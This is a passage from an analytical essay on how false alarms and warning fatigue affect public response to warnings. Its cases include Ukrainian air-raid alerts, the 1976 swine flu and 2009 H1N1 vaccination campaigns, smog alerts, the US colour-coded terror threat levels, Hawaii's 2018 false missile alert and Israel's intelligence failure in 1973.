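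Accounts from later in the war suggest that some people did make this switch. Save the Children's *Children anxious, fearful after 4000 hours of air raid alarms* reports that, four years into the war, many exhausted families were increasingly sheltering in hallways and bathrooms instead of basements or subway stations. The charity gives no rates, and its account does not cover the summer of 2022 specifically. But phone-location data would barely show a family moving to its hallway, which is safer than a bedroom but less safe than a shelter. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) also describes some people rushing to shelters, some taking precautions at home and others ignoring the sirens.

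### Tired of alerts or doubtful of them

To test whether people had learned to distrust the alerts, Van Dijcke and colleagues calculated how often recent alerts in each area had passed without an attack, then compared areas above and below the median. If learning caused the decline, people should have kept responding where alerts were more often right. But the response fell about equally in both groups, whether the researchers counted alerts from the previous three, seven or 14 days.

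This is evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect, in which people adjust to the recent local false alarm ratio, but it is weaker evidence against learning in general. In the updating example from the section on theory, the listener's trust depended on every warning she had ever heard. By August, a resident of Kyiv had months of alerts to judge from, so the last two weeks may have had little effect on their trust.

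An alert also covers a whole region, while a missile hits a few buildings. Suppose each alert in two regions covers a million people, and each attack endangers 100 of them. If an attack follows half of the alerts in the first region and a quarter in the second, a resident's risk per alert is 1 in 20,000 in the first and 1 in 40,000 in the second. The first region's alerts are twice as reliable, but residents of both regions will find that almost every alert passes without harm to them or anyone they know. Both groups could therefore learn that an alert rarely means danger to them personally, and the comparison would show no difference.

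Van Dijcke and colleagues favour warning fatigue as the explanation, based on a further comparison between areas with more and fewer hours under alert in the previous 21 days. Both groups responded about equally in March and April. Later, the response fell further in the areas with more hours under alert, although the researchers describe the extra decline as only marginal in their discussion.

When people spend more hours under alert, they can respond less even if they aren't tired of the alerts. More hours usually bring more false alarms, and Song and Wolfe's driving experiments raised the possibility that people react to the number of false alarms rather than the ratio. More hours under alert also mean more time lost to sheltering. Half of the alerts lasted about an hour or longer, and one in a hundred lasted more than four and a half hours. Someone who can miss one hour of work may not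 be able to miss several a day. By the cost-loss rule, she could reasonably stop going to the shelter while trusting the alerts as much as ever.

People's response to special announcements is also hard to explain by exhaustion alone. Around several days of national remembrance, including Victory Day and Independence Day, the government warned the whole country of credible intelligence about Russian attacks. On those days, people responded about 50% more strongly to local alerts than to similar alerts in the same period. (The paper's introduction puts the increase at nearly double.) People worn out by sirens should be nearly as worn out on Independence Day, but those who ignore alerts because they think most don't concern them have a reason to act when the government says that this one might.

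Van Dijcke and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the government can restore the response by making the risk more vivid. They also found that phone users 275 km further from the front line responded about half as strongly, which fits the idea that people act more when danger feels close. But holidays differ from ordinary days in other ways too, such as fewer people being at work. Still, the increase suggests that people who stop responding can start again, at least for a few days. This is more hopeful than Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' conclusion that lost trust in a warning does not come back.

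### The cost in lives

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated how many casualties the alerts prevented in three steps:

1. They used the early months to estimate how much casualties fell when people moved more after an alert.
2. They estimated how much people would have moved without any alerts.
3. They multiplied the difference by the intensity of the attacks over the whole period.

If nobody would have moved without an alert, the alerts prevented 1,617 casualties, equal to 45% of those that occurred. If people would have taken some shelter anyway, as much as they did in the final months, the alerts prevented 1,269, or 35%. Both percentages are relative to the casualties that occurred, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of the casualties that would have occurred without alerts. Measured that way, the alerts prevented about 26% to 31%.

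They used the same method to estimate the effect of the weaker response on casualties. If people had kept moving as much as in March and April, between 8% and 15% of observed casualties might not have happened.

Both estimates depend on the link between movement and casualties, which is only a correlation. Nobody recorded whether the people who were killed or hurt had tried to reach a shelter. A heavy attack could also knock out mobile networks, making phones appear to move less where more people were hurt. Applying the link from the early months to later ones assumes that people who stopped moving were no longer protected, which is wrong for anyone who had started sheltering in a hallway. If some people had, the weaker response led to fewer additional casualties than estimated. Phones also represent only part of the population, as *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement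 in Ukraine* (2025) points out. People without phones, such as young children and some of the elderly, may also be the slowest to reach a shelter.

Even so, in both countries the harm from weaker responses looks smaller than the benefit of warning people. In Ukraine, the alerts prevented roughly three to four times as many casualties as the declining response added, comparing high estimates with high and low with low. Based on Cho and Kurdzo's coefficients, the false alarm ratio for US tornadoes since 2007 would have to rise by about 90 percentage points to cancel the reduction in casualties associated with a warning. Over the full 20 years they studied, it would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

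The cause of those losses is much less certain than their size. To separate fatigue from distrust in Ukraine, researchers would need to compare regions that spent equal hours under alert but had very different histories of attacks near people's homes. For tornadoes, they would need phone records for the minutes after a warning, matched to the false alarms each household had heard.

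## Case histories of public health alerts

Health officials seldom warn of a pandemic, and when they do, they usually warn a whole country at once. Researchers therefore can't easily compare people who have heard many false alarms with people who have heard few, as they can with tornado warnings, which forecasters issue by the thousand each year. Most of what we know about how pandemic warnings affect later trust comes from the histories of single episodes. Perhaps the best known is the US swine flu programme of 1976, in which the government set out to vaccinate everyone in the country against an epidemic that never came.

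### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, began to report respiratory illness. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the influenza at the base was that winter's ordinary strain. But on February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in four men, including the one who died.

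Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study requested by the next health secretary, count 13 sick men and perhaps 500 infected recruits, judging by antibodies in a sample. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, put the number infected at more than 200. (David Sencer was the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar helped run the programme.)

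The virus had passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. A related virus had killed about half a million Americans in 1918–19. Leading experts also believed that a pandemic always followed this kind of change in the virus's surface proteins, although they had only a few pandemics to judge from. But investigators found no human-to-human cases anywhere else, whether among New Jersey civilians, at other army camps or abroad.

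### How a small chance became a certainty

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on March 10. Most of those present later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%. But Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent influenza researcher, thought one very likely and had just predicted it in the New York Times. Nobody argued about numbers at the meeting. The advisers gave their figures after the winter had passed without a pandemic, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they had been.

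The doubts disappeared as the advice moved up through the government. On March 13, Sencer finished a memo to the health secretary, David Mathews, that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Two days later, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Yet most of the advisers had expected a fairly mild illness even if the virus spread. If they saw a 2% to 20% chance that it would spread, and a 2% to 20% chance that it would then be as severe as in 1918, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was between 0.04% and 4%.

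Sencer and Millar say the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 flu pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up with the White House. But the memo, as Neustadt and Fineberg quote it, mentions the 1918–19 death toll in its second numbered fact.

President Ford announced the programme later that month. Its budget was about $137 million. By the cost-loss rule, a 20% chance of a pandemic would justify spending that much if vaccination could prevent more than $685 million in losses. At 2%, it would have to prevent more than $6.85 billion. Laboratory tests could not show how severe the disease would be, so officials could reasonably have decided either way. No pandemic came that winter, but this doesn't settle whether the decision was sound, because the advisers' own odds made that the most likely result. Congress's auditors at the GAO wrote in 1977 that the health department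 had, in a sense, "lost its gamble".

The same odds limit what the public could learn about the experts. Suppose one adviser's 10% warnings come true 10% of the time, while another's come true only 1% of the time. Nothing happens after 90% of the first adviser's warnings and 99% of the second's, so a single quiet winter does little to tell them apart. If an adviser had said 90%, people would have had good reason to doubt that adviser after a quiet winter, because one would follow only one in ten of a good adviser's 90% warnings. Officials spoke of a strong possibility, and then of a million deaths, which made the quiet winter look like evidence of a blunder even though most of their advisers had expected it.

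The lack of a number also made it harder to change course because, as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, an unknown probability cannot fall. In July, Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely with each week without new cases, but Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, replied that one was still possible and its probability unknown.

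One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked in March what evidence should make officials stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to people, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because a shot takes two weeks to protect someone, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country sooner than that. Kilbourne defended the same view 30 years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

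In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue for a middle course, in which the government would have ordered the vaccine at once but vaccinated people only after a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some officials who had doubted the programme claimed that they could have vaccinated their states within two months of such an outbreak. Nobody tested that claim, and a fast epidemic might have proved them wrong. But no such outbreak came that winter, so the vaccine would have stayed in storage and exposed nobody to side effects.

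### The autumn campaign

Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, mainly because they feared a large number of lawsuits, even baseless ones. In August, Congress made the federal government the defendant for any claims. Sencer and Millar think the manufacturers' demand for protection persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

Vaccination began on October 1. On October 11, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. Millar then estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million of them get a shot, 100 or more would be expected to die within a day by coincidence. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials for not preparing the states and the press for such deaths before the campaign started.

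In November, doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere reported vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. Early estimates were that vaccination raised the risk elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million. Officials suspended the programme on December 16. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, so the estimated risk of death implies about 20 deaths. Only one person, in Missouri, had caught swine flu that autumn without direct contact with pigs.

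The vaccine's risks would have been trivial compared with those of a virus as deadly as the one in 1918, which killed about 1 in 250 Americans. If we count only deaths and assume the vaccine is fully effective, a shot with a 1 in 2 million risk of death is worth having when the chance of such a pandemic is above 1 in 8,000. For a virus that killed 1 in 40,000, the chance would have to be above 2%. Officials could defend the side effect in March, when they thought a pandemic might be coming. By December there was no sign of one, and a rare paralysis was enough to end the campaign.

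### Did people stop getting flu shots?

Many writers say that the 1976 swine flu episode damaged public trust. Begley (1977) wrote in *The Failure of the 1976 Swine Influenza Immunization Program* that it had increased mistrust of immunisation and of government health programmes in general. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* attributes some of Americans' present reluctance about vaccines to the episode.

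Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors, journalists and members of Congress remembered the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme as a fiasco. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that it no longer was. They expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. But they thought the effect on the general public was small, and perhaps good on balance, since millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time. They said nobody had good information about this.

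Vaccination surveys give some. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment published figures from a national household survey in *Cost Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination* (1981):

| Share who had a flu shot | 1975–76 | 1976–77 (swine flu programme) | 1977–78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 1–19 | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Ages 20–64 | 7.8% | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Ages 65 and over | 21.1% | 37.7% | 23.5% |
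| People at high risk | 19.6% | 36.4% | 20.8% |

Vaccination fell steeply after the programme ended, but in every group it stayed slightly above its earlier level. A longer series in CDC's *Influenza and Pneumococcal Vaccination Coverage Levels* shows that 22% to 30% of people over 65 had a flu shot in the other years from 1973 to 1985. In a different survey, the share rose from 33% in 1989 to 52% in 1993. If the episode discouraged older Americans from getting flu shots, the effect was too small or too brief to appear in these figures.

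The survey results can't rule out a smaller effect. Without the affair, vaccination might have risen faster, and the publicity for flu shots could have hidden a loss of trust. The survey also covered only flu shots, so it can't show whether people became less willing to have other vaccines or to believe other warnings.

In the winter of 1978–79, a new federal programme gave fewer than a million doses of flu vaccine in its first four months, according to *XIV Immunization Conference Proceedings*. The proceedings attribute the low number to late deliveries of money and vaccine, and GAO's *The 1978-79 Flu Program* (1979) also cites late and uncertain funding. The low number is therefore not good evidence of distrust left by the 1976 swine flu campaign.

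Fear does not easily explain uptake during the 1976 campaign either. In August, 53% of Americans told Gallup they intended to get the shot, and that share fell gradually after the Pittsburgh deaths. Yet weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million in the week of the deaths to 6.4 million a month later, as more states started their programmes. Pittsburgh vaccinated nearly 43% of its adults, compared with 23% in Philadelphia and 10% in Houston. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that vaccine supply, residents' attitudes, the competence of local health departments and the conviction of a few local leaders explained most of these differences, but they had not been able to check.

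### The 2009 pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus on June 11, 2009. Unlike the epidemic feared in 1976, this one happened, but people disagreed about whether it was severe enough to be called a pandemic. The virus spread worldwide and caused mild illness in most people it infected, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

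Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed WHO's rigid pandemic plans. The Australian magazine Inside Story reports their argument that WHO had recently changed its definition of a pandemic so that the virus no longer had to be completely novel or the disease severe, and that the new virus met only the new definition. They did not think that drug companies had conspired to change it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe was more suspicious. After an inquiry in 2010, it accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear, and complained of secrecy about the experts' links to industry.

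WHO had already convened a review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme. In 2011 the committee reported that it found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic and for lacking a consistent way to describe the disease's severity.

Whether the declaration was a false alarm depends on what "pandemic" means. The virus did spread worldwide, so the warning was correct by WHO's definition. Someone who took "pandemic" to mean something like the 1918 flu would have counted it as a false alarm, much as people in the Southeast counted tornado watches as false alarms when they saw no tornado.

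The clearest sign that attitudes changed comes from France, where the government had ordered enough vaccine for most of the population but few people took it. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues (2013) compared national health surveys and found that the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from under 10% in 2005 to about 38% in 2010. Behaviour seems to have changed too. About 60% of the people whom the health service advised to have the seasonal flu vaccine did so in 2009–10, and about 52% did a year later.

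This is better evidence of a lasting loss of trust than anything from 1976, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a false alarm. The French had also heard about possible side effects and the cost of the government's contracts. Connecting 2009 with how people behaved when Covid-19 arrived in 2020 is even harder. Countries where many people distrusted vaccines in 2009 might have distrusted them again in 2020 for reasons older than either pandemic. To show that the first episode caused the later distrust, researchers would have had to follow the same people from before 2009 until 2020.

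### Three complaints called crying wolf

Critics of both programmes accused officials of crying wolf, but they were making at least three different complaints:

| Complaint | 1976 | 2009 | What a listener should reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event was milder than forecast | No epidemic outside Fort Dix | A pandemic that was mild for most people | How likely such warnings are to come true |
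| The remedy did harm | Guillain-Barré syndrome | Narcolepsy in some children after one of the European vaccines | The cost of taking the precaution |
| The warner had an interest | Suspicion of election-year politics | Suspicion of drug company influence | How far to believe this particular warner |

Only the first is a complaint about a false alarm. Someone who refuses the next flu shot because she remembers the paralysis cases may still believe that an epidemic is coming. In terms of the cost-loss rule, *C*, the cost she assigns to vaccination, has risen, while *p*, her estimate of the probability of an epidemic, has stayed the same. She might still keep her children home from school, but vaccination counts would not show that.

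People can also suspect a warner's motives without a false alarm, as in Rigos and colleagues' evacuation game. Neustadt and Fineberg were convinced that Ford wanted to protect public health and that party politics did not drive the programme. But they found that some advisers also saw a chance to show the country the value of preventive medicine or to raise the standing of their own field. Sencer and Millar, who deny any political motive, concede that the president's press conference and the pictures of his vaccination made people suspect one.

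Officials would need to answer each complaint differently. Stating the odds beforehand helps with the first, but people whose complaint is about the vaccine need evidence that the next one is safer and a promise of compensation if it isn't. Publishing the advisers' names and financial ties helps with the third.

The main weakness of case histories as evidence is that, in practice, the complaints occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Between March and December 1976, Americans saw a predicted epidemic fail to arrive, a fight over liability, news reports of several deaths, a vaccine side effect and a presidential election. There is no comparable population that experienced all but one of these. The large differences in uptake between states and cities could partly solve this problem. If harm from the vaccine or wasted effort put people off, later vaccination should have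 lagged most in places where uptake had been highest. Researchers could test this if local records from those years survive, but they would have to account for places with good health departments, which probably had high uptake both times.

### Smog alerts on consecutive days

Officials issue air-quality alerts often and by a fixed rule, which gives researchers the comparison group that the swine flu cases of 1976 and 2009 lack. In southern California, officials issued a smog alert when they forecast ozone above a set level. The air on days with forecasts just above that level was almost the same as on days just below it, so a difference in people's behaviour was probably due to the alert.

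The economists Joshua Graff Zivin and Matthew Neidell (2009) used this rule in *Days of Haze* to study attendance at outdoor attractions in Los Angeles. Attendance fell on the first day of an alert, but most of the response disappeared on the second day when officials issued alerts two days in a row. After a single day without an alert, people responded to the next one as strongly as before.

Graff Zivin and Neidell explain this pattern by the growing inconvenience of putting off an outing. Suppose avoiding a smoggy afternoon is worth $20 to a family. Postponing a zoo trip from Friday to Saturday causes them $10 of inconvenience, so they wait. Postponing it again, until after their visitors have gone home, would cause $40 of inconvenience, so they go, even though they believe both alerts equally. Distrust explains the pattern poorly. If people had concluded on the second day that the alerts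 were unreliable, one ordinary day would have given them no reason to change their minds.

Short-lived warning fatigue could produce the same pattern, since people might also recover from it in a day. Still, the result shows that response can collapse without any false alarms. The growing burden of complying may also have weakened the response to air-raid alerts in Ukraine. In a pandemic, which is an extreme case, officials who ask people to stay at home for months should expect compliance to fall as the burden grows, even if every forecast proves correct.

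Alerts can also ask people to stop polluting. In *Reconceiving Domestic Burning Controls*, Heydon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people in the UK to use an online system that advised them not to light their stoves when the air was bad. Of those who received an alert, 74% burned less often or for a shorter time. The trial shows that some people will comply with a voluntary alert, but it lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show whether they would tire of the alerts.

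Heydon and colleagues also describe burn bans in the United States, where people who ignore an alert can eventually be fined. In the San Francisco Bay Area, particle pollution fell by 11% to 15% in the first year. Around Los Angeles, officials called ten no-burn days in the winter of 2022–23, and the ban reportedly kept pollution below the legal limit on seven of them. In an example of the preparedness paradox, those seven days would count as false alarms if forecasts were simply compared with measured pollution, even though pollution stayed below the limit because people obeyed the ban.

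## Case histories of security threat levels and intelligence warnings

Terrorism warnings are harder to check than no-burn days, when officials can measure the air afterwards. Officials often have to keep their evidence of a terrorist threat secret, and if no attack comes, they can seldom prove that the warning prevented one. From 2002 to 2011, the United States government used a colour-coded scale for these warnings.

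### Five colours, three in use

Tom Ridge, then the White House's homeland security director, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its five levels were low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). The security researchers Shapiro and Cohen (2007) point out in *Color Bind* that the presidential directive behind the system combined the probability of an attack with its gravity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely huge one. The directive also set no standard of evidence for any level, although a government plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its own threat levels.

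Officials raised the level eight times by mid-2007:

| Date raised | Who was covered | Days in force |
|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2002 | Whole country | 14 |
| February 7, 2003 | Whole country | 20 |
| March 17, 2003 | Whole country | 30 |
| May 20, 2003 | Whole country | 10 |
| December 21, 2003 | Whole country | 19 |
| August 1, 2004 | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 |
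| July 7, 2005 | Mass transit | 36 |
| August 10, 2006 | Aviation (red for flights from Britain, for three days) | Still orange in August 2009 |

The system started at yellow and never went lower, according to a timeline from the Texas television station KVIA. One reason is that nobody had written a procedure for lowering it. Members of a task force that reviewed the system in 2009 felt that the level went up but had no clear way to come down, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*.

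Fear of blame probably also helped keep the level from falling below yellow, which came to mean an ordinary day. An official who lowered the level to green a week before an attack would have had to answer for it, while leaving it at yellow carried little personal risk. Shapiro and Cohen mention scholars who thought the system was partly meant to protect officials from blame.

Officials asked little of ordinary people under the system. In August 2009, when the national threat level was yellow, the Department of Homeland Security told everyone on its *Homeland Security Advisory System* page to prepare an emergency kit and a plan, stay vigilant and report anything suspicious, advice that would be sensible at any level. During the orange alert of December 2003, officials told people to go ahead with their holiday trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran a non-profit group concerned with public warnings,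 asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was serious.

The advice to businesses was hardly more useful. The alert of May 2003 listed possible targets ranging from nuclear plants and dams to petrol stations, and suggested that companies consider installing caller ID. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues that an alert is ineffective if it creates a vague dread and gives people nothing to do (Schneier (2009), in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*). Compliance with such an alert is also almost impossible to measure. A family that flew to see relatives during the December alert was doing what the government had advised, whether it had heeded the alert or ignored it.

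### How people and officials responded

In polls from about 2003 that Shapiro and Cohen collected, 73% of Americans could name the current level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routines because of an alert. The last figure is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because officials had told people to carry on as normal.

Police forces and state governments are a better test because they were expected to take costly measures. For the first orange alert, in September 2002, police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on 12-hour shifts, but they responded less drastically to later ones. Utah raised its state level for the first alert but stayed at yellow for the next few, citing a lack of specific information. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close its borders in a red alert, yet the state's security progress report for 2004–05 mentions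 the colour system only once, in passing.

These are anecdotes, but a government audit points to a similar problem. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) surveyed federal agencies, states and territories about three orange alerts in 2003, and received replies from 26 of 28 agencies and 43 of 56 states and territories. Many said they had first learned of a change in level from the media. They generally had not received specific information about the threat, which made it hard to judge whether they were at risk and what to do.

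Most federal agencies said they were always on high security and had to add few measures during the alerts, while the states varied in how much they did. The auditors did not compare responses across a long series of alerts, so their results cannot show whether false alarms made the states respond less.

The 2009 task force reported "indifference" to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, as quoted in Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). But it also thought the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services and other institutions. Shapiro and Cohen disagree, writing that police had all but ignored the alerts by late 2004. They relied on interviews and local examples, while the task force relied on its members' experience and expert testimony. Neither provides a measured response rate that could resolve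 the disagreement.

If local officials did lose interest, false alarms were only one possible cause. Alerts were expensive, and the federal government repaid part of the cost only to places that held certain grants. Alerts were also vague. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted more detail about the type, place or time of the threat. The government became more specific, and in August 2004 it named individual buildings, including the World Bank's headquarters, according to the Transparency Policy Project. But the Congressional Research Service (2005) still listed vagueness among the system's faults.

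Many people also suspected the government's motives. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the administration lowered the level to yellow, partly so that it could raise it again without going to red when the war began. It raised the level 18 days later. By August 2004, about 40% of Americans thought politics at least partly explained the increases. One study found that President Bush's approval rating rose by nearly three points after major terrorism warnings, which gave him a motive but doesn't show that he acted on it. Such suspicion can arise without any false alarms, as in Rigos and colleagues' evacuation game.

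### Why trust runs down

Shapiro and Cohen describe the loss of trust with Bayes' rule. Let *A* be an imminent attack and *B* an alert. Someone who cannot see the evidence behind the alert has to estimate

Pr(*A* | *B*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*B* | *A*) ÷ Pr(*B*),

where Pr(*B*), the overall chance of an alert, includes alerts when no attack is coming. Every alert that ends without an attack or arrests leads people to think such empty alerts more common. This raises Pr(*B*) and lowers the chance they assign to an attack after the next alert.

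An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an attack is imminent in 1% of months, and the government issues an alert before 80% of attacks and in 5% of quiet months. The chance of an attack after an alert is then 14%. A police chief who has come to believe that alerts occur in 20% of quiet months would put the chance at 4%.

The chief cares about the risk to the places she guards. In the simplest version of the model, that risk is the chance of an attack divided by the number of possible targets, *N*. With 1,000 targets across the country, a chief who fully trusted an alert would put the risk to each building at 0.014%. If the alert named ten buildings, even the distrustful chief would put the risk to each at 0.4%, nearly 30 times as high. In this example, naming the targets gives her far more reason to protect them than restoring her trust would.

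Shapiro and Cohen nevertheless prefer building trust to publishing details. Details can expose the source of the intelligence. They can also make those not named as targets feel safer and take fewer precautions, while the attackers look for an easier target. The group behind the 2002 Bali bombings first considered the US embassy in Jakarta, found it well guarded and moved on to softer targets. This second objection is weaker when attackers can't easily switch targets, for example because they have spent months preparing for one place.

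They propose agreeing on the measures in advance. The federal government, the states and industry would negotiate a list of specific actions, such as doubling the guards at certain plants, and the standard of evidence required for each. A plant manager asked to take an expensive measure could then infer that the intelligence was strong without seeing it. The plan depends on officials keeping to the agreed standards, and they have broken their own before. In 2003, the department promised to raise the threat level only on credible, detailed evidence. In July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for mass transit while admitting that it had no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States.

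Israel's experience seems to support making warnings specific. Its government issued 578 specific terrorism warnings in 2005, more than one a day, and the news media passed some of them on to the public. Shapiro and Cohen credit watchful Israelis, including bus drivers, with stopping several suicide bombers. This suggests that frequent warnings don't necessarily make people stop paying attention, at least where attacks are common. But without figures on how people responded, this example can't show whether they became less watchful as warnings increased.

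### What a quiet alert proves

If an alert passes without an attack, at least three things could have happened:

- Nobody had been planning an attack.
- The police or intelligence services stopped a plot, perhaps in secret.
- The extra security led the attackers to give up, wait or choose another target.

By the definition used for tornado warnings, all of these are false alarms. The second and third are also successes, but the public can't tell them from the first. Officials may not be able to either, because people who abandon a planned attack don't usually report it. Terrorism alerts are therefore harder to check than Ukraine's air-raid alerts, which researchers could compare with records of attacks. Unlike a tornado forecast, a terrorism alert can also change whether the event takes place, which makes it subject to the preparedness paradox.

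Two weeks after the September 2002 alert began, the White House lowered the threat level. It cited "the disruption of potential terrorist operations in the United States and abroad" among its reasons but named no operation. Shapiro and Cohen write that none of the eight alerts ended because a terrorist cell had been disrupted. Only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests, in London, and the two found no evidence that the alert had led to them. The public could not tell which account was right. The White House's claim was weak evidence by itself, because politicians gain from claiming a success whether or not they had one.

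How far trust should fall after a series of alerts with no attack depends on how often the extra security stops real plots. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that half of the government's alerts concern real plots (a good service) or that only a tenth do (a poor one), and she never hears about plots that were stopped. If half of all real plots still go ahead despite the alert, five alerts in a row with no attack should lower her belief that the service is good from 50% to 23%. If the extra security stops nine plots in ten, her belief should fall only to 45%, because attacks would then follow only 5% of alerts, even from a good service.

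The better the protection, the less anyone can learn from the absence of attacks. When no attack comes, the listener has little reason to stop trusting the government, but the government can't cite the absence as evidence that its alerts were right.

The task force wanted officials to brief the country after each alert. These briefings would help more when officials could describe a plot they had stopped than when they had to keep the details secret. Officials would usually not know about attacks that an alert had deterred.

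### Alerts that expire

In 2011, the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. For its most urgent alerts, officials must believe that a threat is "credible, specific, and impending", according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. Every alert has an expiry date, which the department can extend if the threat persists. Someone now has to decide to continue an alert, whereas before someone had to decide to end it. The task force had asked for a similar change that would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep the level high. It had also asked for alerts limited to the regions or industries at risk, with advice on what to do.

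These changes address the faults police and state officials had complained about, but for years nobody could test whether they improved the response. Grossman's Stanford thesis, *The Problem of Warning* (2015), notes that the new system had issued no alerts since it began. It therefore had no false alarms, but it also gave no warning of the bombs that killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013.

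In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security added bulletins about the general threat of terrorism. According to a page from the department, it issued one in May 2017 and another that took effect that November and ran for six months. A bulletin explains more than a colour does, but an unbroken series of bulletins about a continuing threat has much the same weakness as nine years at yellow. To measure the effect of the new design, researchers would need to compare how police forces or companies respond to specific alerts and to general bulletins, ideally when the requested measures cost about the same.

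### A false alarm that nobody disputed

On the morning of January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii received an emergency alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent it by mistake during an exercise. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. State officials publicly admitted the mistake that day, so it was clear that the alert had not deterred an attack.

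Like the siren failures in Carnation, Hawaii's false missile alert gave people a reason to doubt the equipment, training and procedures for sending alerts, but not the military's ability to detect a missile. The state then began to require two people to send a missile alert, so a resident who knew this could reasonably trust the next alert more than the false one.

A resident who spent those 38 minutes waiting to die might fully accept officials' explanation of the error and still spend the first minutes of the next alert looking for confirmation. A missile from North Korea would arrive in well under an hour, so even a short delay could matter. A single survey taken soon after the scare would mostly record anger and relief, so researchers would have to follow the same residents for several years to find out whether trust recovered.

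### Israel in 1973

Political leaders can ask to see the evidence behind a secret warning, so they should depend less than the public on a warner's track record. Israel's experience in 1973 suggests that a false alarm may still mislead them.

That spring, reports indicated that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost in 1967. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army for war in a redeployment known as Blue-White. Eli Zeira, head of military intelligence since the previous October, disagreed with them. No attack came in May, but on October 6 Egypt and Syria attacked together and took Israel by surprise. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed.

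The political scientist Richard Betts describes the effect of the spring alert in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). Israel's commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. Elazar had been wrong in May, so he lost credibility with his colleagues when he challenged the intelligence officers. He complained that he could no longer argue against them effectively, and he was unable to persuade them in October, when he was right.

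This is the clearest claimed case of a cry-wolf effect inside a government, but the evidence for it is thin. Betts cites a personal communication from Michael Handel, another scholar of the war, four years after it. Elazar resigned in 1974 after an official inquiry blamed him for the army's lack of readiness. If he made the complaint after the war, he had a reason to stress how little influence he'd had.

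The story also differs from the fable because there were two rival warners. The quiet spring discredited Elazar and made Zeira look like the better judge, but it should not have changed their standing much. If Elazar had put the chance of war at 30% and Zeira at 10% (invented figures), an observer who had trusted them equally should still have given Elazar a 44% chance of being the better judge after no war came. Preparing for war was expensive, but being caught unprepared was far worse, so by the cost-loss rule Israel could have justified repeating the preparations many times.

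People who always predict peace are usually right. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was about to break out. He is supposed to have said, "I was only wrong twice." He would have missed both world wars and still been right about 96% of the time.

Elazar may not have been wrong in May. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who argued in 1976 that if an attacker cancels his plans because he has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction that saved the country will look false. If Egypt called off an attack because of Blue-White, Elazar lost credibility for preventing it. Even Israelis who could inspect their own intelligence could not see why the Egyptians had held back, so they could not verify the warning any more than the American public could verify an orange alert.

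### Other explanations for the October surprise

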